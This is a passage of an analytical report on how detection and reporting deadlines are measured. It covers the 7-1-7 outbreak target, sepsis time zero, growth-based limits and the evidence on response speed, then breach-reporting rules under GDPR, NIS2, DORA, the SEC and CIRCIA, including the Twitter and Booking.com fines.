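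The start of the clock also depends on location. The Alliance advises countries to apply the target at least where an event first emerged, and allows them to start a new clock at the first case in each further location. The cholera outbreak at Elegu, with its detection time of 1 day, used a local clock. Ssemanda and colleagues report that the family had spent a month in a settlement in South Sudan that had its own outbreak, probably imported from Sudan, where cholera had been spreading since September 2023. The 1-day figure is a fair measure of how quickly border staff detected the outbreak, but it does not cover the months before the family reached them.

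Uganda used a local clock again in 2026, for an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, another cause of Ebola. *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* dates emergence to 8 May, the date of the earliest case to cross the border, and detection to 14 May, so detection took 6 days. Fifteen of the 20 confirmed cases had come from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Before adding such results to a regional average, analysts should check that they are not treating Uganda's prompt detection of cases within its borders as prompt detection of the outbreak itself.

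### Time zero in sepsis care

People can disagree about when a gradual process began even when they have the full record, a written rule and some training. The best evidence comes from hospital care for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that can develop over hours or days. Since October 2015, US hospitals have had to report whether they gave patients with severe sepsis a set of tests and treatments within 3 and 6 hours of "time zero".

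Under this measure, known as SEP-1, the clock starts when a clinician writes that the patient has severe sepsis, or when the chart shows the last of three things that must appear within 6 hours of one another: a suspected infection, at least two signs of inflammation (such as fever or a fast heart rate), and at least one failing organ.

Rhee, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Variability in determining sepsis time zero and bundle compliance rates*, randomly selected 80 cases from three large teaching hospitals. The hospital employee who officially scored SEP-1 and two doctors or pharmacists with an hour's training independently reviewed each case.

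| How close the three answers were | Cases |
|---|---|
| Within 1 minute | 29 of 80 (36%) |
| Within 1 hour | 47 of 80 (59%) |
| Within 3 hours | 54 of 80 (68%) |

Agreement to within one minute is a strict test, and a disagreement of ten minutes would seldom matter. The last row is more worrying because it shows that the reviewers differed by more than 3 hours in about a third of cases, and 3 hours is the whole time allowed for the first set of treatments. The largest gap was 11.6 days.

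The hospitals' official reviewers judged that 19 of the 80 cases met the measure, or 24%. The stricter clinician at each hospital judged that 9 did, or 11%. So the choice of reviewer could halve a hospital's apparent performance, though some of the difference may come from disagreements about the treatments as well as the start time. The clinicians also had less practice than the official reviewers, and more training might have brought them closer together.

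Agreement was much worse when sepsis began after admission. All three reviewers agreed in 4 of 25 such cases, compared with 25 of 55 cases in which sepsis began in the emergency department or on the day of admission. A patient who deteriorates on a ward has days of notes, many copied from earlier notes, and any of them might contain the first mention of infection. Slow hazards outside hospitals present the same difficulty, because the longer the record before anyone recognises the problem, the more possible starting points it contains.

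A simpler rule would help. CHA's *Identifying Time Zero* (2019), a reference sheet, contrasts SEP-1 with the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's rule, which starts the clock for an emergency patient at triage. A Portuguese study, *Reducing mortality in severe sepsis*, started the clock at hospital arrival because that time did not depend on a doctor's judgement. The study acknowledged that this earlier start may have lowered the measured compliance. It also suggested that starting at diagnosis could falsely reassure doctors, since a hospital that took a day to recognise sepsis could still treat it "on time".

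### Four starts for one slow hazard

There are several ways to set time zero for a gradual hazard, and a numerical example helps compare them. In an invented district, typhoid is endemic and clinics normally see about 10 cases a week. A water main cracks, and cases start to grow by about 10% each week. The first nine weekly counts are 10, 11, 12, 13, 15, 16, 18, 19 and 21. The district's outbreak threshold is 20 cases in a week.

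- Day 0: the first patient whom the leak infected falls ill, as investigators later establish.
- Day 28: a routine test finds sewage bacteria in tap water. The result goes into the water company's database and nobody reads it.
- Day 42: residents complain that the water smells, and the company logs the complaint.
- Day 63: the ninth week ends with 21 cases.
- Day 68: an analyst at the health office compares the count with the threshold and records an outbreak.

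| Clock starts at | Start | Time to detection | 7-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First linked illness | Day 0 | 68 days | Missed |
| Evidence first available | Day 28 | 40 days | Missed |
| First warning | Day 42 | 26 days | Missed |
| Threshold fixed in advance | Day 63 | 5 days | Met |

Zambia's growth rule would give no start date because these cases take more than seven weeks to double and never grow to 1.5 times their earlier level within three weeks. Growth rules catch sudden outbreaks well, but catching a slow hazard also requires a fixed ceiling on the number of cases.

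**A threshold fixed in advance** is the easiest start to defend. Everyone knows the rule before the event, two analysts with the same counts will get the same date, and a search for earlier patients changes that date only if it changes the weekly counts. But the 5-day result leaves out the nine weeks when the hazard was growing below the threshold. Suppose the district lowers the threshold to 15. Cases reach it on day 35, the analyst again takes 5 days, and detection comes on day 40, four weeks sooner than before. The measured time is still 5 days, so it does not show this large improvement.

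The lower threshold produces more false alarms. If ordinary weeks vary randomly around 10 cases (following a Poisson distribution), about one week in 12 will reach 15 by chance, or about four false alarms a year. A threshold of 20 would produce one roughly every five or six years. Thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities involve a similar trade-off between early detection and false alarms.

**The date evidence was first available** is the best start for finding information that nobody used, such as the unread water test here. Ugwu and colleagues mention a real example from Uganda's 2022 Ebola outbreak, in which 26 of 43 early patients had first gone to private clinics with poor links to the national surveillance system. The weakness of this start is that it depends on hindsight. One bad water sample looks like evidence of an outbreak because investigators know what followed, but the company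 may have had twenty similar results that led to nothing. Tying the date to a routine event makes it less arbitrary. For Ebola and Marburg, *Uganda's experience in establishing an electronic compendium for public health emergencies* uses the earliest contact between a patient and the health system, which requires no judgement about what staff should have suspected.

**The date of the first warning** is usually recorded, and it is a fair starting point for judging the organisation that received the warning. Legal reporting deadlines similarly run from the organisation's "awareness" of an incident. As a measure of detection, however, the first-warning date leaves out everything that happened before the warning. In Uganda's malaria case, nobody raised an alarm for months, so the clock would not have started during one of the worst delays described here. Organisations that discourage warnings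 would also tend to get better results.

Reporting two clocks together avoids most of these problems. One starts at the best estimate of when the hazard began, which analysts revise as they learn more. The other starts at a fixed date, such as when the threshold was crossed. The typhoid outbreak would then have a detection time of 68 days from the first linked illness and 5 days from the threshold. The 63-day difference is how long the outbreak took to reach the threshold. A manager can see that faster analysts would save at most 5 days, whereas someone reading the water tests could have saved up to 40.

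Reporting both clocks also keeps a thorough investigation from counting against the district. If investigators later find a linked patient who fell ill two weeks earlier, the onset clock rises to 82 days, but the threshold clock stays at 5 and the event still meets its target. If the district lowers its threshold and detects events sooner as a result, the onset clock shows the improvement. The threshold clock is the better basis for a pass rate because later discoveries seldom change it, but the onset clock gives a better idea of how much harm the delay allowed.

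Two numbers are harder to remember than one, and the target appeals to politicians because it is simple. Officials might also quote only the shorter figure. A ministry could reduce that risk by always publishing both figures in the same table, with the rule behind each start date and the date of the last revision.

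## Setting the target number

The number of days in a target can be based on what health systems can achieve, judging by their past speed, or on what the hazard requires, which depends on how fast it grows and how large it can become before responders lose control. These two approaches can give very different numbers, and the ones in 7-1-7 come mostly from past speed.

### Where 7, 1 and 7 came from

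According to the 7-1-7 Alliance, Resolve to Save Lives began setting the target with data on past outbreaks, including a study of WHO's African Region. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* (Impouma, Roelens and colleagues, 2020) examined 296 outbreaks from 2017 to 2019 and found a median of 8 days to detection and 3 days to notification.

The designers compared these figures with the median incubation periods (the time from infection to first symptoms) of diseases that cause epidemics. They presumably reasoned that people infected by the first patient fall ill roughly one incubation period later, so a system that detects the outbreak within that time finds it while it is still small.

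The study used different milestones from 7-1-7, so its medians of 8 and 3 days cannot be compared directly with the limits of 7 days and 1 day. Its "detection" was the date on which national authorities heard of the outbreak, and its "notification" was the country's first report to WHO. The study's first interval therefore ends close to what 7-1-7 calls notification, for which the target allows 7 + 1 = 8 days, the same as the median. The 3-day median describes a later step that 7-1-7 does not measure. On this reading, health systems would meet the first two limits together by doing every time what they already managed about half the time, which is a fair interpretation of the Alliance's phrase "ambitious yet achievable".

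Depending on the baseline, though, past performance could have justified a detection limit of anything from four days to four weeks. Impouma and colleagues had the dates to time detection for only 184 of the 296 outbreaks. The median time to detection fell from 14 days for outbreaks that began in 2017 to 4 days for those that began in 2019, although some 2019 outbreaks that were detected slowly may not have reached the database before the analysis. *Early detection of cholera epidemics to support control in fragile states* (Ratnayake, Finger and colleagues, 2020) cites two older reviews with much longer medians of 27 days for African outbreaks from 1996 to 2014 and 29 days for outbreaks in fragile states from 2000 to 2010. The definitions differ somewhat between these sources.

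Existing regional rules probably narrowed the choice. WHO's surveillance strategy for the region already called for fewer than 7 days between the first illness and the report to the district, a report within 24 hours for the most urgent diseases, and action within 48 hours of notification. The Alliance describes 7-1-7 as aligned with these rules, though its 7-day limit for detection is slightly looser, because the regional 7 days also include the report to the district.

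The second 7 has the least evidence behind it. Few researchers had published data on how long response actions take, so the designers used their judgement to extend the 48-hour rule into a limit for completing all seven actions. The pass rates in the later five-country study, between 49% and 71% for each limit, show that the limits are achievable, but not whether an outbreak that meets them is still small enough to contain.

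### What growth requires

Suppose a hazard doubles every T days while nobody acts against it. A delay of d days contains d/T doublings, so a hazard that starts at size N_0 grows to:

```
N(d) = N_0 × 2^(d/T)
```

| Doubling time | Growth in 1 day | Growth in 7 days | Growth in 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | × 1.41 | × 11 | × 181 |
| 5 days | × 1.15 | × 2.6 | × 8 |
| 15 days | × 1.05 | × 1.4 | × 2 |
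| 60 days | × 1.01 | × 1.1 | × 1.2 |

The 7-1-7 target allows 15 days in total. In that time, an outbreak that doubles every 5 days grows to 8 times its original size, while one that doubles every 15 days grows to only twice its size.

Turning this into a target requires a judgement about how large the hazard can get before responders can no longer contain it. If that size is C, the longest tolerable delay is:

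```
d_max = T × log2(C / N_0)
```

Ratnayake and colleagues assumed that responders could contain a cholera outbreak of up to 20 cases, and acknowledged that the number was arbitrary. An outbreak that starts with one case reaches 20 after 4.3 doublings. If it doubles every 5 days, the health system has about 22 days, roughly a week more than the 15 days that 7-1-7 allows. If it doubles every 2 days, the system has fewer than 9 days, and responders can meet all three limits while the outbreak still passes 20 cases before the response is complete. On these assumptions, 15 days is short enough for hazards with a doubling time of about 3.5 days or more.

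Extra capacity adds little time against a fast hazard. A district that doubles the number of cases it can handle gains one doubling time, which is 5 days in the slower example and 2 days in the faster one. If the hazard grows twice as fast, the time available halves. Fast hazards therefore call for earlier detection, or for actions that staff can start without waiting for approval.

The formula depends only on the total delay, so it doesn't justify dividing 15 days into 7, 1 and 7. With a 5-day doubling time, an outbreak that misses the detection target but has every response action running by day 13 would be about a quarter smaller than one that meets all three targets on day 15. Separate limits are still useful because they show which part of the system was slow, but an organisation that cares mainly about harm should also limit the total delay, measured until the start of whichever action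 slows the spread. For measles this may be vaccination, which can start well before or well after the other six actions.

A target based on growth also goes out of date when the hazard changes, as CrowdStrike's 1-10-60 rule did when intruders became faster.

### Where the formula fails

Steady doubling describes the first few cases badly because whether a patient infects a whole household or nobody depends largely on chance. Michel, Gaudart and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating effectiveness of case-area targeted response interventions against cholera in Haiti*, identified 452 local outbreaks in one part of Haiti between 2015 and 2017. The median outbreak had 3 cases and lasted 5 days. Nearly half never received a complete visit from a response team, so many ended without one.

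Ratnayake and colleagues simulated cholera outbreaks that began with 3 cases and in which each case infected an average of 2.5 other people. The median outbreak had 12 cases after 10 days and 18 after 30, far fewer than if cases had kept doubling. The 30-day figure is hard to reconcile with the model's inputs, because 3 cases would lead to a total of about 29 after two rounds of infection at that rate, and the researchers estimate that a month allows time for about six rounds.

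The simulation shows more convincingly that the initial number of cases matters. With 10 initial cases instead of 3, the median outbreak reached 34 cases in 10 days, and fewer than 1% of outbreaks stayed below 20. A target based only on days doesn't account for this difference.

Growth also slows when a disease begins to run out of people to infect. *How mathematical modelling can inform outbreak response vaccination* (Shankar, Hartner and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of Angola's 2015–16 yellow fever outbreak. In the model, a 60-day delay in deploying vaccine more than doubled deaths, and a 180-day delay increased them fivefold. If deaths had kept doubling every 60 days, the longer delay would have increased them at least eightfold. The formula therefore tends to overestimate the harm from very long delays.

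Some hazards do not grow. If contaminated flour poisons four people a day until someone recalls it, the fifteenth day of delay harms as many people as the second. A single release of toxic gas may do all its damage within hours, in which case the delay that matters most is the time before patients get treatment. Targets for these hazards should be based on the daily rate of harm or on how soon treatment must begin.

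### Evidence that speed helps

The argument from growth depends on the assumption that faster action leaves fewer people ill. Mayigane and colleagues put this strongly in 2023, writing that any delay in detection, notification or response directly affects the outcome. Data from real outbreaks support only part of that claim.

*Association between timeliness of detection, notification and response* (*BMJ Global Health*, November 2025) covers 84 outbreaks in Uganda from 2017 to 2022. Slower detection was strongly associated with more cases, more deaths and longer outbreaks. But slower notification was associated with fewer cases and deaths, and the time to the initial response had no significant association with outcomes. Resolve to Save Lives, which helped create 7-1-7, carried out the analysis with partners, so it had no obvious motive to produce the last two results.

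The researchers attribute the notification result to reverse causation, in which larger and more severe outbreaks prompt officials to report faster. Suppose that each day of delay makes an outbreak 10% larger. An outbreak of 50 cases alarms officials, who report it after 1 day, when it has grown to 55. An outbreak of 5 cases seems minor, so they report it after 5 days, when it has grown to 8. Delay made both outbreaks larger, but in the data the slower report is associated with the smaller outbreak.

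The same process could hide a benefit from faster response. If teams go first to the worst outbreaks, early responses will be associated with bad outcomes even when they save lives, and the two effects may roughly cancel out. The Ugandan analysis also timed the initial response, whereas the final limit in 7-1-7 is for completing all the applicable actions, so the result is weak evidence against that limit.

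For detection, reverse causation should work the other way, because large outbreaks are easier to notice and so should be detected sooner. Slow detection was associated with large outbreaks despite this. But other biases could exaggerate the link. If researchers count an outbreak's duration from the first illness, one that took 40 days to detect must have lasted at least 40 days. Investigators also search more thoroughly for earlier cases in large outbreaks, which pushes the start date back and lengthens the measured delay. Remote districts with poor clinics may also detect outbreaks late and lose more patients. The Ugandan data make it likely that faster detection helps, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how many cases it would prevent.

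The Haitian study is a better test because it compares outbreaks of one disease that were similar in size at the start. Response teams visited the homes of patients and their neighbours. A visit counted as complete if the team decontaminated the premises, taught people how to avoid cholera and handed out chlorine tablets to treat water. Michel and colleagues compared 238 outbreaks by the time from the start of the outbreak to the first complete visit.

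| First complete visit | Outbreaks | Median cases from day 4 | Adjusted reduction in cases (95% confidence interval) | Median duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 day | 107 | 0 | 76% (59–86) | 3 days |
| At 2 days | 43 | 1 | 68% (40–83) | 9 days |
| At 3 to 7 days | 40 | 2.5 | 50% (9–72) | 13 days |
| After 7 days | 48 | 4.5 | Comparison group | 26 days |

The researchers counted only cases from the fourth day onward. The number of cases in the first three days did not differ significantly between the groups, so teams don't seem to have chosen outbreaks by their early size. They did tend to arrive sooner where more laboratory tests had confirmed cholera. The researchers adjusted for this and for population density, earlier cholera, vaccination and the date.

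The 76% figure probably overstates the benefit, because an outbreak that died out within four days had little chance of receiving its first visit on day 8. The slowest group therefore likely contains more of the outbreaks that were going to last anyway. The steady improvement from one group to the next is still good evidence that speed mattered.

These results suggest that 7-1-7 is too slow for cholera, at least where mobile teams are ready to go. A response could meet all three limits and still fall in Haiti's slowest group. The frequency of visits also mattered. Outbreaks that received at least one complete visit a week had 59% fewer cases (11–81) than those that received fewer than one every four weeks. A target that measures only the time to the first visit does not capture how often teams return.

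Models are useful for estimating how much harm a delay does, but less useful for testing whether speed helps, because their builders assume that vaccination or isolation reduces spread. The estimated harm varies enormously. If deaths in Angola doubled with a delay of about 60 days, a one-week delay would have increased them by roughly 8%. At the other extreme, *Modeling Case Burden and Duration of Sudan Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak* describes a model of Uganda's 2022 outbreak. The model's baseline prediction was 193 cases, reasonably close to the 164 that Uganda reported. With a delayed or uncontrolled response, it predicted outbreaks on the scale of the West African epidemic, which had about 28,600 cases.

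Comparing outbreaks within one country provides only weak evidence that speed helps. Resolve to Save Lives' *How Uganda improved its Ebola response in just three years* attributes the rapid spread of the virus in 2022 to slow detection and response. In 2026, Uganda met all three limits for its Bundibugyo outbreak, and the *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* recorded only five infections inside the country by 8 July. This is what one would expect if speed helped, but the two outbreaks involved different viruses and the later one began with cases from across the border, so the difference cannot be attributed to speed alone.

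### One number or several

The 7-1-7 Alliance chose a single target for all infectious diseases to keep assessment simple and standard. Countries can still break down their results by disease. The Alliance argues that the target is useful even for the few diseases that health systems can rarely detect within 7 days, because its main purpose is to find and remove delays.

That works well for reviewing individual outbreaks but less well for comparing pass rates. In the African data, the median time to detection was 2 days for food- and water-borne diseases and 28 days for vaccine-preventable ones. About three-quarters of the food- and water-borne outbreaks were detected within 7 days, while about three-quarters of the vaccine-preventable ones took 8 days or more. Impouma and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the number of confirmed cases needed to declare an outbreak, which is one for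 cholera but several for most vaccine-preventable diseases.

The mix of diseases can therefore affect a country's overall pass rate. Suppose that two countries each detect 75% of food and water outbreaks on time and 25% of vaccine-preventable ones. If four-fifths of the first country's outbreaks come from food and water and the rest are vaccine-preventable, its pass rate is 65%. If the second country has the reverse proportions, its pass rate is 35%, although both countries perform equally well on each kind of disease.

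The alternative is to set tiered targets. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) describes Thailand's 2015 law, which names 13 dangerous diseases, including Ebola, plague and Nipah. Health workers must report these within 3 hours, and an investigation must follow within 12 hours. For 57 other diseases, the law allows 7 days for reporting, and the investigation deadline varies by disease.

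This list can't be based on speed of spread alone, because it includes extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, which spreads slowly but is very hard to treat. A sensible tier has to reflect the harm each case does as well as how quickly cases multiply.

Nobody can apply a rule for Ebola until someone suspects Ebola, so tiers can speed up what happens after detection but do much less for detection. Thailand's results fit this pattern, with 95% of events involving the dangerous diseases meeting the 7-1-7 notification limit but only 71% meeting the detection limit. It makes sense to use tiers for notification and response, and to base any faster detection rule on signs a clinic can see before it has a diagnosis, such as fever with unexplained bleeding.

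A hazard's growth rate can provide a starting point for the response tiers. A ministry that will accept an eightfold increase before control begins can allow three doubling times in total, which is 6 days for a hazard that doubles every 2 days and 45 days for one that doubles every 15. It can then shorten the limit for diseases that kill a large share of patients. If no district has ever met the resulting limit, the ministry should keep it as the standard and add an easier interim target. If it relaxed the standard instead, people might gradually come to assume that the achievable number was safe.

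WHO has a much more demanding goal for detection. According to allAfrica, a new strategy from WHO's Hub for Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence aims for every country to be able to detect and understand emerging threats within 24 hours of their appearance by 2030. If an outbreak doubles every 5 days, detecting it after 1 day instead of 7 would mean catching it at less than half the size.

Whether the goal is realistic depends on what "appearance" means. If it means the first public sign, such as a local news report, the goal may be realistic, because the Hub's software already scans thousands of sources a day for such signs. If it means the first illness, as in 7-1-7's rule for non-endemic diseases, a patient would have to seek care and a clinician would have to recognise the threat within a day. Three-quarters of the African outbreaks took 2 days or more to reach national authorities, and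 a quarter took at least 28. A 24-hour limit may be a good goal for research and investment, but if it were used as a pass mark, most outbreaks would miss it for years, and it would be hard to tell from the pass rate which countries were improving.

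## Deadlines in data protection and cybersecurity law

A health ministry that misses the 7-1-7 target gets a worse score, but a company that misses a legal deadline for reporting a computer break-in can be fined. Nearly all such deadlines limit the time from when an organisation knows of an incident to its first report, so they resemble the "1" in 7-1-7. None of the laws below sets a limit in hours or days for detection.

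### Six reporting regimes

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data. The NIS2 Directive covers sectors such as energy, transport and health, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks and other financial firms. In the United States, listed companies report serious incidents to investors on Form 8-K, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filing. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will cover a large part of the US economy once its rules are final. India's national computer emergency team, CERT-In, issued directions in April 2022 that bind companies and government bodies.

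| Regime | What starts the clock | First report due | Recipient | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Awareness of a personal data breach | 72 hours, where feasible | Data protection authority | Missing details, in phases |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours (early warning) | National incident response team or other competent authority | Fuller notification within 72 hours of awareness; final report within a month of that notification |
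| DORA | Classification of an incident as major | 4 hours, and no more than 24 hours from awareness | Financial supervisor | Intermediate report within 72 hours of the first; final report within a month of the latest intermediate one |
| SEC Form 8-K | A finding that the incident is material | 4 business days | The public, through an SEC filing | Amended filing with details missing at first |
| CIRCIA (not yet in effect) | Reasonable belief that a covered incident has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours after any ransom payment | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Supplements as new information appears |
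| CERT-In directions | Noticing an incident, or hearing of it from someone else | 6 hours | CERT-In | Further details within a reasonable time |

Some of these limits are flexible. Article 33 of the GDPR (*CHAPTER IV Controller and processor*) allows an organisation to report after 72 hours if it explains the delay, and requires no report if the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. But organisations must otherwise report "without undue delay", which can mean sooner than 72 hours. The lawyer Thomas Helbing calls the 72 hours an outer limit, not a buffer, in *Notification to the Supervisory Authority (Article 33 GDPR)*.

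DORA's 24-hour limit has a larger gap. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025), a firm that has not classified an incident as major within 24 hours has 4 hours to report it once it does. A firm that takes five days to recognise how serious an incident is can therefore report on the fifth day and still be on time. A supervisor could ask why the classification took so long, but checking whether the firm met the deadline would not reveal a problem.

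The SEC's rule has a similar weak point. The four days start when the company concludes that an incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must reach that conclusion without unreasonable delay, a standard that is easier to dispute than a fixed number of days.

NIS2 (EUR-Lex, 2022) requires countries to set maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for organisations it classes as essential. For those it classes as important, the figures are €7 million and 1.4%. If a data protection authority has already fined an organisation for the same conduct, the cybersecurity authority cannot fine it again.

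Unusually, NIS2 also sets a deadline for the authority that receives an early warning. The authority must reply without undue delay, and within 24 hours where possible, with initial feedback and, if asked, advice on limiting the damage. The time from warning to reply is close to the warning-to-decision interval, although the reply need not contain a decision and the directive provides no fine for an authority that replies late.

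### What was in force in late 2026

CIRCIA became law in March 2022, but companies have no duty to report under it until CISA's final rule takes effect, which had not happened by November 2026. Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) reports that CISA published a draft in April 2024, missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and then set a target of May 2026. CISA missed that target and another in September. It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that the review was still pending on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) forecast that the rule would take effect in early 2027.

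The draft rule's scope could still change. CISA estimates that the draft would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes September Date for Final Cyber Incident Reporting Rule* reports that many commenters wanted a smaller scope, clearer terms and a closer fit with other federal rules. The 72-hour and 24-hour limits are less likely to change because Congress wrote them into the law.

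The GDPR's 72-hour deadline also remained in force in the EU, although governments had agreed to lengthen it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Under the proposal, described in Mondaq's *Europe's Digital Omnibus*, organisations would have 96 hours to report a breach and would report only those likely to pose a high risk to people. The Commission also wanted a single reporting portal, run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It would take reports under the GDPR, NIS2, DORA and two other laws, according to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR*.

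Member governments announced their position on 21 October 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the position keeps the 96-hour deadline and the high-risk threshold. It describes the deadline as new, but the Commission had proposed it a year earlier. The governments rejected the single portal. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) reports that they prefer a national entry point in each country, supported by an EU-level information point. On 24 November, negotiations were still waiting for the European Parliament to adopt its position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). EU leaders hope to finish by the end of 2027.

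A longer deadline would also mean that results measured against it could not be compared directly with earlier ones. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 breach reports in a year, of which 300 arrive after 72 hours, including 100 that arrive between 72 and 96 hours. With a 96-hour deadline, the late share would fall from 30% to 20% even if every organisation took as long as before. The high-risk threshold would also remove many reports of minor breaches, and nobody knows in advance whether those reports tend to be late. A regulator that wanted to compare the years would need to publish the hours between awareness and report, as well as the share on time.

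### One intrusion under three laws

All six reporting deadlines run from when an organisation knows or concludes something about an incident, not from when the intruder gets in, so an organisation that detects nothing breaches none of them.

The effect is easiest to see with dates. An invented payments company is based in Dublin, has shares listed in New York and files the same SEC forms as American companies. In 2026 it has the following trouble:

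- Monday 2 February: an intruder logs in with a stolen password.
- Monday 9 March, 11:00: an analyst looking into an unfamiliar program confirms that someone has broken in.
- Monday 9 March, 20:00: the company classifies the incident as major under DORA.
- Tuesday 10 March, 15:00: investigators establish that the intruder copied customers' records.
- Thursday 19 March: executives conclude that the incident is material to investors.

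| Regime | Clock starts | First report due | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | 9 March, 20:00 | 9 March, midnight | 35 |
| GDPR | 10 March, 15:00 | 13 March, 15:00 | 39 |
| SEC | 19 March | 25 March | 51 |

If the company sends its DORA notification at 23:00 on 9 March, the intermediate report is due by 23:00 on 12 March. The final report is due a month later, on 12 April, but that is a Sunday, so the company has until noon on Monday 13 April.

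The company can meet all these deadlines even after a dwell time of five weeks. If the analyst had ignored the unfamiliar program until June, the deadlines would have moved to June too, and the company could still have met them. Better monitoring even adds a small legal burden, because a company may have to report each extra intrusion it finds.

Other legal duties partly correct for this. NIS2 requires organisations to manage security risks, and the maximum fines for failing to do so are the same as for late reports. The GDPR has a security duty too. To enforce these duties, however, a regulator has to show that an organisation's security was inadequate, which is much harder than comparing two timestamps to show that a report was late.

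DORA comes closest to recording the time between an incident's occurrence and its detection. The Commission's standards require the first notification to include the time of detection, the intermediate report the time of occurrence, and the final report the time of resolution. A supervisor could use these times to calculate how long every major incident went undetected, including the 35 days in Dublin, although no rule limits that period. It could also publish the results by type of firm, which would give banks a detection benchmark without any new reporting.

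### How regulators date awareness

The GDPR does not define awareness. In joint guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities treat an organisation as aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that an incident has compromised personal data. Helbing likewise describes awareness as the point of sufficient certainty. Suspicion alone does not start the notification period, and the guidelines allow a short investigation first.

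Awareness therefore comes later than detection in 7-1-7, which requires only a first record of the event. Organisations can also gain time if warnings stay with junior staff or contractors, because senior managers may then never become certain of the event. Two decisions from December 2020 limit how much time organisations can gain this way.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Twitter €450,000 after a bug in its Android app made some users' private posts public when they changed their email address. A researcher's report of the bug reached a contractor on 26 December 2018. Security staff at Twitter's US company began to examine it on 2 January, after the holidays, and the company's lawyers advised treating it as an incident on 3 January. Staff then left the data protection officer off the incident ticket. Twitter's Irish company, which was legally responsible for European users' data,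 learned of the breach on 7 January and reported it on 8 January.

Twitter argued that the clock started on 7 January, which would have made the report prompt. The Commission decided that the Irish company should have been aware of the breach by 3 January at the latest, so the 72 hours ran out on 6 January. The US company was processing data on the Irish company's behalf. The GDPR requires such a processor to pass on news of a breach without undue delay, but sets no limit in hours. If the clock had started only when the news reached the Irish company, any delay by the US company in passing it on would not have counted towards the 72 hours. The Commission also found a separate infringement because Twitter's records of the incident were too poor to show whether it had complied.

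The Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a data breach late. Criminals had tricked staff at 40 hotels in the United Arab Emirates into giving up their login details for Booking.com's system, and obtained the data of more than 4,000 customers, including the credit card details of nearly 300. The authority held that Booking.com knew enough for the reporting period to start on 13 January 2019, after a hotel had told it about the fraud. The company reported the breach on 7 February, 22 days after the deadline of 16 January. It had argued that the period should start in early February, by which time its security staff had investigated. The authority considered the hotel's report to its ordinary contacts at the company sufficient, because those contacts should have alerted the security staff at once.

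The choice of start date changes both results completely:

| Clock starts at | Twitter | Booking.com |
|---|---|---|
| The company's date | 1 day | About 3 days |
| The regulator's date | 5 days | 25 days |
| Bug report reaches the contractor | 13 days | Not applicable |

In both cases the regulator counted from the date the organisation would have known if its internal reporting had worked, so an organisation does not gain time by passing a warning along slowly. Like any measure that starts at a warning, however, this one excludes earlier delays. The code behind Twitter's bug, for example, dated from 2014, more than four years before anyone reported the bug.

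Neither decision came quickly, and the fines were trivial for companies of that size. The decisions probably matter more as guidance on how regulators determine the date than as a deterrent.

### Late, empty and duplicate reports

Regulators have some of the data needed to judge compliance. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, for example, publishes breach reports in bands by how long organisations took to make them, with a cut-off at 72 hours. The percentage recorded as made within 72 hours can be calculated from these bands, but it covers only the reports received and leaves out breaches that organisations detected and wrongly did not report. It also depends on awareness dates that the organisations supply. Booking.com's case shows that using an organisation's own date can reduce the measured delay from 25 days to 3.

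The GDPR requires organisations to document every personal data breach, including those they do not have to report, in enough detail for the authority to verify compliance. By inspecting a random sample of these internal records, an authority could estimate how many reportable breaches went unreported and how many reports gave too late a date for when the organisation became aware of the breach, although it would still miss breaches that nobody detected.

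Short deadlines can also produce too many reports. In September 2018, four months after the GDPR took effect, James Dipple-Johnstone, then a UK deputy information commissioner, said his office was receiving about 500 calls a week on its breach line. In roughly a third of these calls, the organisation decided after talking to his staff that it did not need to report the breach. He also complained that some reports were incomplete. When he gave these figures, few organisations had any experience of the rule.

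The SEC had a related problem with companies that used its new item on Form 8-K before deciding whether an incident was material, or after deciding that it was not. Filing early to be safe makes a company look fast but gives investors less information. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC division that oversees company filings, asked companies to put both kinds of disclosure under a different item, so that investors could tell which incidents had been judged material.

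Duplicate reports are the most common complaint. The Dublin company must file at least five reports: three under DORA, one under the GDPR and one to the SEC. Each goes to a different recipient or at a different time, with different contents. A working paper from the Council of the EU warns that multiple reporting channels may discourage reporting, lower compliance and distract companies from handling the incident, and that the resulting data are not comparable.

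CIRCIA will add to the overlapping reporting duties in the United States. About 72,000 defence contractors and subcontractors within its scope already report to the Department of Defense, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026). Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that their existing 72-hour duty will continue, as will the SEC's rule for listed companies. An exception will reduce the overlap for companies that have already reported to another federal agency, but only if CISA has an information-sharing agreement with that agency.

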